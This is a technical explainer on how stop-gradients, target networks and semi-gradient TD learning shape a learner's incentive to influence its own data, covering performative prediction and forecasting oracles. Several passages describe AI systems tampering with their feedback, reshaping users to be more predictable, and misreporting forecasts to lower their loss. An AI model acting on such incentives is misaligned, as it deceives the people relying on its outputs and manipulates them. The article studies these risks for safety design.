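# How stop-gradients and target networks shape what a learner is incentivized to influence

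## Gradient paths, influenced data and the meaning of incentive

Stop-gradients and target networks are machine-learning techniques that hold a quantity fixed during a training update, even though that quantity depends on the system being trained. Engineers mostly use them to make training simpler or more stable, but they also change which effects on the world a system is rewarded for. This matters when a system's outputs affect the data that later train or score it, as happens with recommenders, credit models, traffic forecasts and assistants that learn from user ratings.

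Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a content recommender judged by how accurately it predicts users' clicks can raise its accuracy by making better predictions or by changing users so that they are easier to predict. The accuracy score does not distinguish between the two. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's input distribution caused by the learner's own outputs. A crash predictor trained only on summer data also faces a distributional shift when the roads become snowy, but its outputs did not cause that shift.

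A recommender can change who its users are. For example, an outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and lose moderates. A recommender can also change what its existing users like, since exposure to a fake news story makes the story seem more accurate and so presumably raises interest in it. Such influence isn't necessarily bad. A working collision alarm makes its own warnings come out false because drivers brake, which is what the alarm is for.

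This feedback loop does not require a sophisticated learner. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform boosted celebrity sleep-reminder videos for a limited time. Users' responses to these videos can enter the data from which the recommender next learns, and the boost could outlast the campaign only through that data.

### Two ways for a parameter to change the loss

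A model's *parameters*, written θ, are its adjustable numbers. The *loss* is a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are, such as the squared gap between a prediction and the outcome. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then shifts every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss.

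Textbook training assumes that the examples come from a fixed source. Research on *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts, drops that assumption. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey this work and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys a model with parameters θ. D stands in for the whole *data-generating process*: whatever produces the learner's inputs, outcomes and feedback, people included. The expected loss is then

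L(θ, D(θ)) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on a single data point z. The parameters enter this expression once through the model's outputs and once through the data. By the chain rule the gradient is a sum:

full gradient = output term + data term.

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) derives the two terms by writing the loss as L(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ sets the model and θ₂ sets the data. The derivative with respect to θ₁ is the output term, which measures how the loss would change if the predictions changed and the data stayed fixed. The derivative with respect to θ₂ is the data term, which measures how the loss would change if the data changed and the predictions stayed fixed. Both derivatives are then evaluated at θ₁ = θ₂ = θ.

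*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a simple example. The model predicts a single number θ, and the outcome z varies randomly around an average of εθ, so ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The loss is ½(z − θ)². In the gradient of the expected loss, the output term is (1 − ε)θ and the data term is ε(ε − 1)θ, which add up to (1 − ε)²θ.

With ε = ½ and θ = 1, the output term is 0.5 and the data term is −0.25. The full gradient is 0.25, so leaving out the data term only makes the step too long. With ε = 2 and θ still 1, the outcome averages 2, twice the prediction. The output term is then −1, and gradient descent on it raises θ toward the outcome. But the data term is +2, so the full gradient is +1. Leaving out the data term now reverses the direction of learning, because the loss after the world has reacted would fall only if θ went down.

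Ordinary training omits the effect of θ on the data from the gradient. The program takes a batch of data, averages the gradient of the loss over it, and updates θ. The batch contains no record of how θ helped to produce it. Usually there is little choice, because the modeller does not know how the data respond to θ. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) estimates the response by deploying slightly altered models and measuring how the data change. The paper also offers a less demanding variant, but the basic method needs two extra deployments per parameter at every step, which is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters.

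Hamaguchi and colleagues treat the missing data term as a defect. In their example, a seller sets profit margins to maximize profit. With sales volumes held at today's level, a higher margin always increases profit, so the output term favors raising prices, and only the data term reflects the lost customers. Krueger and colleagues consider a case where the omission may be desirable. In a recommender, the data term is the part of the gradient that would reward the system for reshaping its users, so a designer may prefer to omit it.

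### The stop-gradient operator

A programmer can also make this omission on purpose with the *stop-gradient* operator, written here as sg. It returns its input unchanged, but differentiation treats the result as a constant, so its derivative is zero. The documentation of JAX, a Python library that computes derivatives automatically, shows that at x = 3, x² and sg(x)² both equal 9, but the derivative of x² is 6 and the derivative of sg(x)² is 0.

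The operator can also block one gradient path and leave another open. At x = 3, the product x · sg(x) also equals 9, but its derivative is 3 because only one of the two factors is treated as variable. Ordinary training does the same with the loss, in effect descending L(θ, D(sg(θ))) even when the code contains no explicit stop-gradient.

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) finds the same structure in game theory. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies, taken as given. If the other players know a player's strategy and react to it, the strategy affects that player's payoff both directly and through their reactions, but at equilibrium the player optimizes only the direct effect. Demski calls this "a kind of mathematically weird thing to do", but also thinks it is often what people want. For example, when beliefs and reality disagree,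 the beliefs are supposed to change.

A stop-gradient changes the parameter update but not how the parameters affect the world, so D still depends on θ. If a recommender's posts made its users angrier before the stop-gradient was added, they still do so afterwards, but the anger no longer contributes to the next parameter change through the data term. The stop-gradient also doesn't push the parameters towards values that would avoid influencing the users.

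### Within-step and across-step paths

The expression L(θ, D(θ)) combines two routes of influence that training methods treat quite differently. Suppose that at each step a learner receives an input and gives an output. An outcome then arrives, and the loss scores the output against it.

The *within-step path* runs from an output to the outcome used to score it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that predicts that a small country road will be the fastest way home from a concert. Many drivers follow this advice, and the road jams. The forecast's error is then the difference between the predicted travel time and the one the forecast caused.

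The *across-step path* runs from an output to later inputs, and through them to later losses. For example, a recommender that shows a polarising article today may lose a click from a moderate reader, but if enough moderates leave, next month's audience is more uniform and easier to predict.

Demski argues informally that ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, puts little pressure on the across-step path. A network might be able to answer one question slightly worse in order to make a later question much easier. The gradient on the later question strengthens whatever parts of the network answered it well. It does not specially strengthen the parts that made it easy, which training has already penalized for the worse answer. The same parts may happen to do both jobs, but Demski expects this arrangement to be fragile, because other parts can benefit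 from the easier question without incurring the earlier penalty.

The essay calls these "very rough intuitions", and Wei Dai objected in a comment that they cover only influence on *other* questions. Training might still produce a model that lowers its loss on the current question by overwriting the stored answer or the stored loss. Others in the thread doubted that training would favour such a complicated goal, but an argument about influence on other questions still doesn't establish whether a model would tamper with the answer or loss for the current one.

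### Reinforcement learning

Several of the methods at issue come from *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by reward instead of by correct answers. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the system (here an *agent*) chooses an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward* and moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy's parameters. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total that training tries to raise is

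r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

When the discount factor γ is near 1, the objective intentionally rewards the agent for steering towards good future states, whereas with γ = 0 only the current reward counts.

Setting γ = 0 leaves the within-step path in place. A common training rule, the policy gradient, makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. The rule needs no derivative through the environment, because it picks up the action's effects on reward by trial and error. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can press a button to increase its own feedback score. If pressing it raises the score at that same step by enough, a policy gradient with γ = 0 makes pressing more likely. (The paper's remedy, decoupled approval, trains on feedback about an action drawn separately from the one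 the agent takes.) Training can therefore reward influence on the world even when no derivative passes through it.

### What "incentive" means

In everyday speech, an incentive is a reason to do something, and people argue about whether a learner can have one. The technical definitions refer only to performance and training, so they don't depend on the answer.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three grades of incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. In the recommender, an incentive to drive some users away is present whenever some types of user are easier to predict than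 others. It is hidden if the training method never accounts for the effect of recommendations on the user base. Even if it is revealed, the learner may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles drive away which users.

Researchers routinely hide incentives from learners by withholding the test set, since, as Krueger and colleagues note, there is always an incentive to fit a model to the test questions. The incentive still exists and would matter again if the test set leaked. Good behaviour is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, because the learner may have lacked the capacity or the data to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will pursue any incentive revealed to it.

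Uesato and colleagues define incentives by what a training algorithm does to a policy. An algorithm has a *convergence incentive* for a policy if the policies it produces converge to that policy with probability one. The *update incentive* is the direction in which one expected training step pushes the policy. They call update incentives aligned if, in every state, the expected step does not lower the supervisor's true approval, meaning approval before any tampering. They formalize these incentives because a system too weak to tamper today may have a more capable successor trained under the same incentives.

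The convergence incentive is close to what Krueger and colleagues mean by "revealed", since both concern where training leads. The update incentive has no counterpart in their scheme, and it can differ from the end result of training. In the example with ε = 2, a learner that follows only the output term is never rewarded for moving the outcome, because each step only brings the prediction closer to the latest data. But the outcome moves away as the prediction approaches it. Repeatedly retraining in full takes θ from 1 to 2, then to 4, then to 8, and the influence on the data grows without limit.

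"The learner has no incentive to do X" is a weaker claim than "the learner will not do X". *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this difference precise using diagrams in which arrows represent causes. An incentive to control a variable requires a chain of arrows from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. In a recommender rewarded for clicks, the chain runs from posts to users' opinions to clicks. If the designers instead rewarded the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original tastes, the chain through opinions would be broken, but posts would still affect opinions. The paper's definition of incentive explicitly excludes such side effects, even when every optimal policy produces them.

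A learner can still influence something it has no incentive to influence, and whether that is safe depends on the thing. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) require it to be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but concede that proving stability is an open problem. The fake-news effect is some evidence against this suggestion, since mere exposure shifts belief even when nobody intends it to.

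"The learner will prevent X" is another distinct claim, and it often describes unwanted behavior. Krueger and colleagues do not want to stop people's preferences from changing naturally, for instance in response to good arguments. A recommender with an incentive to *preserve* its users' preferences would gain by keeping a persuasive article from them, whereas one that merely lacks an incentive to change those preferences gains nothing from the article's effect on them, whether it shows the article or withholds it.

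## Predictions that change their own outcome

The simplest learner that influences its own data is a forecaster that announces the probability of one event. It reports a number q between 0 and 1, people react, and the event then happens with probability f(q), where f summarizes the effect of their reaction. Each report affects only the outcome used to score it, so only the within-step path is present.

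*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this case because one proposal for safe AI is to build an *oracle*, a system that makes forecasts but doesn't autonomously pursue goals. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI estimates the risk of a bank run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, which makes the run more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect on a single borrower. A lender judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk of default.

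### Stable and optimal reports

A *scoring rule* grades a reported probability once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the event has probability p gets the best expected score by reporting p. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

Squared error is strictly proper. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't, so that the loss is (y − q)². When the event has a fixed probability p, the expected loss is

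(p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecast's error. The second is the outcome's variance, which is largest at p = ½ and zero when the outcome is certain. If p is fixed, the report can't change the variance, so the best report is q = p. The logarithmic score, used as the cross-entropy loss for language models, is also strictly proper.

When the report affects the probability, p becomes f(q), so the variance also depends on the report. Like the recommender, the forecaster can then lower its loss by making the outcome easier to predict.

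Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for a model whose predictions change their own outcome. Here, L(q, p) is the expected loss of report q when the event has probability p.

- A report q* is *performatively stable* if it minimizes L(q, f(q*)) over all q. The probability stays at the value that q* brought about while the candidate reports vary.
- A report is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes L(q, f(q)) over all q. Each candidate report faces the probability that it would itself bring about.

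Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points, where q = f(q). If q* is stable, it is a best report against the probability f(q*). The only such report is f(q*) itself, so q* = f(q*). Conversely, if q* = f(q*), then q* is the true probability, and strict properness makes it the best report. This holds whatever the shape of f. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality cannot be refuted from the data it induces.

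In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson restate the difference as a game. One player chooses the report q to score well against p, and the other chooses p to match f(q). If both move at once, the Nash equilibria are the fixed points. If the reporter moves first, it can account for the other player's response, so its best move is the performatively optimal report.

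### A worked example

Suppose an event has probability f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q when the forecaster reports q. Its probability is then 0.2 if the forecaster reports 0, and 0.7 if it reports 1. Solving q = 0.2 + 0.5q gives a fixed point of 0.4. The report there equals the event's probability, so the expected loss is the outcome's variance, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

To count the effect on the world, substitute f(q) for p in the expected loss. The squared terms cancel and leave

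expected loss = 0.2 + 0.1q.

The expected loss is lowest at q = 0, where the true probability is 0.2. The squared gap between the forecast and the true probability is 0.04, and the variance of the outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, for a total of 0.20. Reporting 0 instead of 0.4 adds 0.04 in error but reduces the variance by 0.08.

The gradient splits into the same two terms as before. The output term is 2(q − f(q)) = q − 0.4, and the data term is (1 − 2q) × 0.5 = 0.5 − q. Their sum is 0.1 for any report q. A stop-gradient on f(q) keeps only the output term. With a step size of 0.5 and a first report of 0.8, training with and without the stop-gradient proceeds as follows.

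| Step | Stop-gradient: report | Stop-gradient: true probability | Full gradient: report | Full gradient: true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.650 | 0.525 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 16 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.200 |

The stop-gradient run halves its distance from 0.4 at every step. The full-gradient run reaches 0.4 at step 8 and then passes it. At 0.4 the forecast is perfectly accurate and the output term is zero, but the data term is still 0.1, so training keeps lowering the forecast, which makes it inaccurate again.

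The incentive to under-report is present in both runs, because a report of 0 really does earn a lower loss. The stop-gradient hides it.

Both forecasters still influence the event. The accurate report of 0.4 makes it twice as likely as a report of 0 would. If the event is a bank run, the inaccurate forecaster does less harm, but only by luck, because squared error rewards a more certain outcome whether it is good or bad. With f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, for example, the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1q, so the full gradient drives the report to 1 and the probability of a run to 0.8, compared with 0.6 at the fixed point.

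### How far apart the two standards are

The output term is zero at any fixed point, and for squared error the data term is (1 − 2q) times the slope of f. So an accurate report strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if small changes in the report don't affect the event, or if the report is exactly one half.

Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction f for which that fixed point is unique but not optimal. This happens even when f has a slope below 1, so that the outcome's probability changes less than the forecast does. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the optimal report almost surely misstates the probability, unless it is at the very edge of the range. In their simulation of 948 random linear reactions with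 five possible outcomes, the optimal report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution.

The accurate report can even be the one with the highest expected loss. If f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, the accurate report is the fixed point, 0.5, and its expected loss is 0.25. Reports of 0 and 1 each have an expected loss of 0.20, and the losses of all other reports fall between these two values. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites worst-case constructions of this kind, where stable solutions maximize the loss after the world has reacted.

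When predictions only weakly influence the outcome, the stable model is close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by a quantity proportional to how strongly the data react to the model. For squared error and a reaction of slope s, their bound is 2s. A slope of 0.05 therefore keeps the two reports within 0.1 of each other, but a slope of 0.5 gives a bound of 1, which any two reports satisfy.

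A different scoring rule can help. With two outcomes and a known limit on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules whose optimal reports come as close to the truth as a designer likes. But these rules penalize errors far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 2/3 and a few cents for one near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring optimal reports arbitrarily close to the truth. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

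Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the variance from the score. In the example this leaves (f(q) − q)², or (0.2 − 0.5q)², which is lowest at q = 0.4 even when the forecaster accounts for its whole effect on the world, so no stop-gradient is necessary.

The scorer doesn't know f(q), but can estimate the error from several cases that received the same forecast. If the event happened in a fraction p̂ of n cases, the estimate is

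(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

Its average is exactly the squared error of the forecast for any n ≥ 2. Because n must be at least 2, it suits a lender with thousands of similar applicants better than a newspaper predicting one bank run.

Splitting influence among many forecasters also weakens the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market in which the public sees a weighted average of the traders' reports, and each trader earns a score for their own report. In their example, ten equal traders would settle on a report of about 0.389 and a hundred on about 0.399. Together, the traders move the event as much as a single forecaster would, but each gets only a small part of the benefit.

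### Gradients inside and outside the average

Treutlein and Hudson's main result concerns the order of two operations. Training can differentiate the loss on each outcome and then average, or it can average the loss over outcomes and then differentiate. With data from a fixed source, the order makes no difference. When the probability of an outcome depends on the report, the two give different gradients:

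average of the gradients = gradient of L(q, sg(f(q))),

gradient of the average = gradient of L(q, f(q)).

At q = 0.8 in the example, the event happens with probability 0.6. The gradient of (y − q)² is 2(q − y), which is −0.4 if the event happens and 1.6 if it doesn't. The average is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.4, which is the output term. Averaging the loss before taking the gradient gives 0.2 + 0.1q, whose gradient is 0.1.

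Ordinary training takes the gradient inside the average, whether it uses single outcomes or batches, and this is where its implicit stop-gradient comes from.

The *backwards-facing oracle*, a design by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, does the same with a forecaster's average loss over all past outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the oracle's reports converge, they converge to a fixed point. In the worked example, if each report is the best fit to all past outcomes and each outcome equals its expected value, the reports run 0.8, 0.6, 0.55, 0.525. They approach 0.4 more slowly than the stop-gradient run in the table because the average always includes the early outcomes.

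Whether training converges to a fixed point depends on the slope of f there. For a strictly proper rule with positive curvature, the stop-gradient update is the gap between the true probability and the report, f(q) − q, multiplied by a positive number. If the slope is below 1, a report slightly above the fixed point is also above the true probability, so the update lowers it. If the slope is above 1, the true probability rises faster than the report, so a report slightly above the fixed point is below the true probability and the update raises it further.

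Treutlein and Hudson prove local convergence when the slope is below 1 and the steps are small enough. The published paper extends the result to any number of outcomes, provided that the strength of the world's reaction at the fixed point is less than the ratio of the scoring rule's smallest curvature to its largest. For squared error, this ratio is 1.

These proofs assume direct access to f(q). For learners that see one sample at a time, the paper relies on a parallel result from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020).

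### Regret and prediction error

The results so far concern particular update rules, but another theorem covers any learner with *sublinear regret*. Regret is the amount by which the learner's total loss exceeds that of a benchmark, and it is sublinear if the average regret per round goes to zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues compare the learner with the best expert who knows the probability f(q) that each of the learner's reports q brought about. The expert is scored on the outcomes that the learner caused, so its best report is f(q). For squared error, the learner's average regret then approaches its average squared prediction error, (f(q) − q)². They prove that for strictly proper scoring rules, under mild continuity and variance conditions, a learner has sublinear regret if and only if its total prediction error is sublinear.

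By this measure, a forecaster that always reports 0 in the worked example has a regret of 0.04 per round, because its loss is 0.20 and an expert who reports 0.2 has a loss of 0.16. A forecaster that always reports 0.4 has a higher loss but no regret on average.

The ranking reverses if the expert is instead scored on the outcomes its own reports would cause. Reporting 0.4 then has a regret of 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 per round, and reporting 0 has none. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work on performative prediction that defines regret this way. Under that definition, only learners that approach the performative optimum have sublinear regret. A claim that an algorithm has "no regret" is therefore little evidence of its honesty unless we know whether the expert is scored on the outcomes caused by the algorithm's reports or by its own.

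### When no accurate report exists

If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, but it may have none if it jumps. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid infections exceeds one half. Infections are low with distancing and high without it, so every forecast turns out wrong. If the model is repeatedly retrained on the latest outcome, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

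Such jumps occur in practice. Public schools often assign extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin in which the actual likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

They prove that a weaker kind of stability is still achievable by running a no-regret algorithm and deploying one of the models it produced over time, chosen at random. On average over the data that this mixture brings about, no single alternative model would have done better by more than a gap that shrinks with more rounds. Gradient descent on a convex loss is one such algorithm, and the result holds however the data respond.

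Randomizing also avoids a computational obstacle. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding a single stable model becomes PPAD-hard, or as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general games, once the data respond slightly too strongly to the model for retraining to be guaranteed to converge.

This guarantee is fairly weak for a forecaster. In the Covid example, retraining on the full history brings the forecasts close to one half, while high and low infections alternate. No constant forecast would fit that record better. But each forecast determines the outcome that follows it, so an expert who knew how policymakers react would have a loss of zero, while the forecaster's loss is about 0.25 per round.

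### Estimators that restore the path

With the same loss function, training can lead to 0.4 or to 0, depending on how it estimates the gradient. Several standard estimators give the forecaster credit for its effect on the outcome.

A policy gradient method can treat the report as an action and learn its effects by trial and error. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example chooses between reporting 0 and reporting 0.4. The average loss is 0.20 for a report of 0 and 0.24 for a report of 0.4, so training shifts probability towards 0.

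A *Q-function*, a table or network that estimates the average loss for each possible report, does this in two stages. The first stage is ordinary regression on randomly chosen reports. In the example, the Q-function would accurately learn losses of 0.20 for a report of 0, 0.24 for 0.4 and 0.30 for 1. The incentive to influence the event enters in the second stage, when the forecaster picks the report with the lowest estimated loss, in this case a report of 0.

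Izzo and colleagues estimate the missing data term directly. Their algorithm, performative gradient descent, begins with a few ordinary updates and records how the data change as the model changes. In the example, the first two stop-gradient reports are 0.8 and 0.6, and the event then happens with frequencies of about 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing the change in frequency, 0.1, by the change in the report, 0.2, gives the slope of 0.5. The algorithm then adds the data term, (1 − 2q) × 0.5, to every later update.

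Two rounds of ordinary data are enough here because there is only one parameter. In general, the method needs at least as many past deployments as parameters, and it needs an assumed form for the data distribution.

Izzo and colleagues developed the method because they think stable points fail to achieve the main goal of training, low loss after deployment. In one of their examples, the stable parameter is twice the optimal one. Their criticism makes sense for a seller who cares about profit. But when a forecaster's readers want to know the probability of a bank run, the same correction trains the forecaster to misreport it.

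A hyperparameter search that compares training methods by accumulated score can also restore the path, even if every method contains a stop-gradient.

Most research on performative prediction has still pursued stability. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) says that methods for finding the optimum require much stricter conditions. The two examples above show one reason. When the probability is fixed, squared error is a convex function of the report, which makes it easy to minimize. When the report's effect on the probability is included, the function becomes linear if the slope of f is 0.5 and concave if the slope is 0.6.

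### The case for stop-gradient forecasters

Treutlein and Hudson prefer forecasters with a stop-gradient for two reasons. Such a forecaster reports what it believes, which gives people better information for their decisions. It also lets designers look for questions with only one fixed point and check in advance that this fixed point is safe.

Their other reason is that the forecaster does not optimize its choice among fixed points. For example, forecasts of a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of a bank run might both be self-confirming. A forecaster that maximizes its score would choose the one with the higher expected score, whereas under a stop-gradient, which one it learns to give depends on where training started and on details of the procedure.

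This removes a goal from the choice, but it doesn't make the result good. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that any rule a system uses to choose among self-consistent answers gives it a way to steer the world. The paper instead proposes an oracle that reports a set of values.

Treutlein and Hudson also warn that an oracle with a stop-gradient "may optimize outcomes to find fixed points". The stop-gradient limits what training rewards, but a capable model can still reason about its readers. Suppose a model learns only from historical data, which it cannot influence, so steering never helps it in training. It may still learn an accurate picture of the world and a habit of matching its reports to that picture. Once people read its forecasts, following that habit means finding a report that remains true after publication, and the model may have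 to work out how readers would react to each candidate. Even if it seeks only accuracy, the model could then choose a forecast that comes true because it causes a panic.

The published paper adds that, on new questions, a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded. Showing that the update points towards fixed points is therefore not enough to predict what the trained model will do.

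Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence. Boeken and colleagues offer a way to do this for some questions, by making the forecast conditional on the variable through which it would affect the outcome. In the Covid example, a forecaster can predict high infections without distancing and low infections with it, and both predictions remain true whichever policy the government chooses.

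A conditional forecast can still influence which action a decision-maker takes. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which the decision-maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. If the forecaster reports these accurately, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the decision-maker doesn't take the first action.

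A stop-gradient removes the reward for this false forecast because it ignores how the forecasts affect the choice of action. But it doesn't correct the forecast. If the forecaster happens to start with those two numbers, every observed outcome comes from the second action, so training has no data with which to raise the 0.2.

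## Semi-gradient temporal-difference learning

A stop-gradient on the outcome removes a forecaster's training reward for influencing that outcome. Reinforcement-learning algorithms also use stop-gradients, but their agents still learn to influence what happens next. This is because the stop-gradient in *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, holds constant the agent's own estimate of the rewards to come, rather than the world's response to a report, as in the forecaster's loss.

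This estimate is the *value* of a state, V(s), meaning the discounted total of rewards that the agent can expect from state s onwards under its current policy. If the agent receives a reward r and moves to a state s', then on average V(s) should equal r + γV(s'). TD learning adjusts V to make this true. It doesn't wait for the later rewards to arrive, but uses V(s') in their place. Training one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. The gap between the target and the current estimate is the TD error:

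δ = r + γV(s') − V(s).

### Two gradients from one squared error

Suppose the loss is ½δ². The parameters θ enter it twice, through V(s) and through V(s'). Write ∇V(s) for the gradient of V(s) and α for the step size. Differentiating both values and stepping downhill gives the *residual gradient* update:

θ ← θ + αδ(∇V(s) − γ∇V(s')).

Placing a stop-gradient on the target changes the loss to ½(r + γ sg(V(s')) − V(s))². The second term disappears, leaving the *semi-gradient* update:

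θ ← θ + αδ∇V(s).

For example, suppose a table stores a separate value for each state, with V(s) = 0.5, V(s') = 1, r = 0, γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The TD error is 0.5. The semi-gradient and residual-gradient updates both shrink this error by raising V(s) to 0.55. The semi-gradient update leaves V(s') at 1, but the residual-gradient update also lowers it to 0.95, without any evidence about what happens after s'.

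Leemon Baird proposed the residual gradient in 1995. It is true gradient descent on a fixed measure of error, so it converges under standard conditions, although *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes that it may converge slowly. Most later systems still used the semi-gradient. In *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy and White (2026) give the widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms DQN, SAC and PPO as examples.

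### The A-split example

A standard textbook example shows a problem with the residual gradient. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability, for a reward of 0. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Rewards are not discounted, and a table stores a separate value for each state.

| State | True value | Semi-gradient | Residual gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
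| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The true values do not minimize the squared TD error, because the move from A is random. With the true values, the TD error is 0.5 on a move to B and −0.5 on a move to C, and the second transition has no error, so the average squared error over the two transitions is 0.125. With the residual-gradient values, every TD error is 0.25 or −0.25, and the average squared error is 0.0625. The residual gradient reaches this lower error by moving the values of B and C towards the value of A, even though the reward is always 1 from B and always 0 from C.

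The forecaster in the bank-run example similarly lowered its loss by making the outcome less variable. Here the targets for A become less variable, while the world stays the same. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to bend the targets is present under both updates, because bent values have a lower squared error, but the stop-gradient hides it.

One proposed fix is to average the TD error over the possible next states before squaring it, so that the true values have zero error. But an unbiased estimate of the resulting gradient needs two independently sampled transitions from the same state, which in practice requires a simulator that can return to that state.

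Even two samples don't help if the learner cannot tell some states apart. Suppose A is really two states that look identical to the learner, one of which always leads to B and the other always to C. Every transition is now deterministic, so a second sample would repeat the first, and the residual gradient again converges to 0.75 and 0.25. The semi-gradient still gives 1 and 0. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* also cites an earlier comparison in which a small averaged error of this kind was a poor indicator of a good policy, unless states appeared in the training data about as often as the best policy would visit them.

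The semi-gradient has a different weakness. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, 2026) explains that semi-gradient updates generally don't follow the slope of any single loss function and can be unstable. Suppose one parameter w sets two values, V(s) = w and V(s') = 2w, and every reward is 0, so the correct answer is w = 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for s is 1.8w, which is further from zero than the estimate whenever w is nonzero. If training updates only s, with a step size of 0.1, each semi-gradient step multiplies w by 1.08, so a nonzero w grows in magnitude without limit. Each residual-gradient step multiplies w by 0.936, so w shrinks toward zero.

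The stop-gradient leaves the target's movement out of the gradient, but the target still moves because the two values share a parameter. The same thing happened with the predictor that retrained towards an outcome twice as large as its prediction. Target networks slow this movement by computing the target from a delayed copy of the value network.

According to Elelimy and White, the semi-gradient update is guaranteed to converge only when the value is a linear function of the parameters and the data come from the policy under evaluation. Deep reinforcement learning usually violates the first condition and often the second. Settai proves convergence for a noisy version of the update with two-layer neural networks, in the limit of very wide layers.

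### Why the agent still learns to steer

The semi-gradient stops the learner from adjusting its targets to suit its predictions. It leaves in place the learner's incentive to influence future states.

Take an agent that can invest or do nothing. Investing costs 1 now and brings a reward of 3 at the next step, and doing nothing brings 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for investing is

−1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7.

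The agent therefore learns to invest, although no gradient passes through the next state. V(s') affects the earlier decision through its numerical value, which a stop-gradient leaves unchanged.

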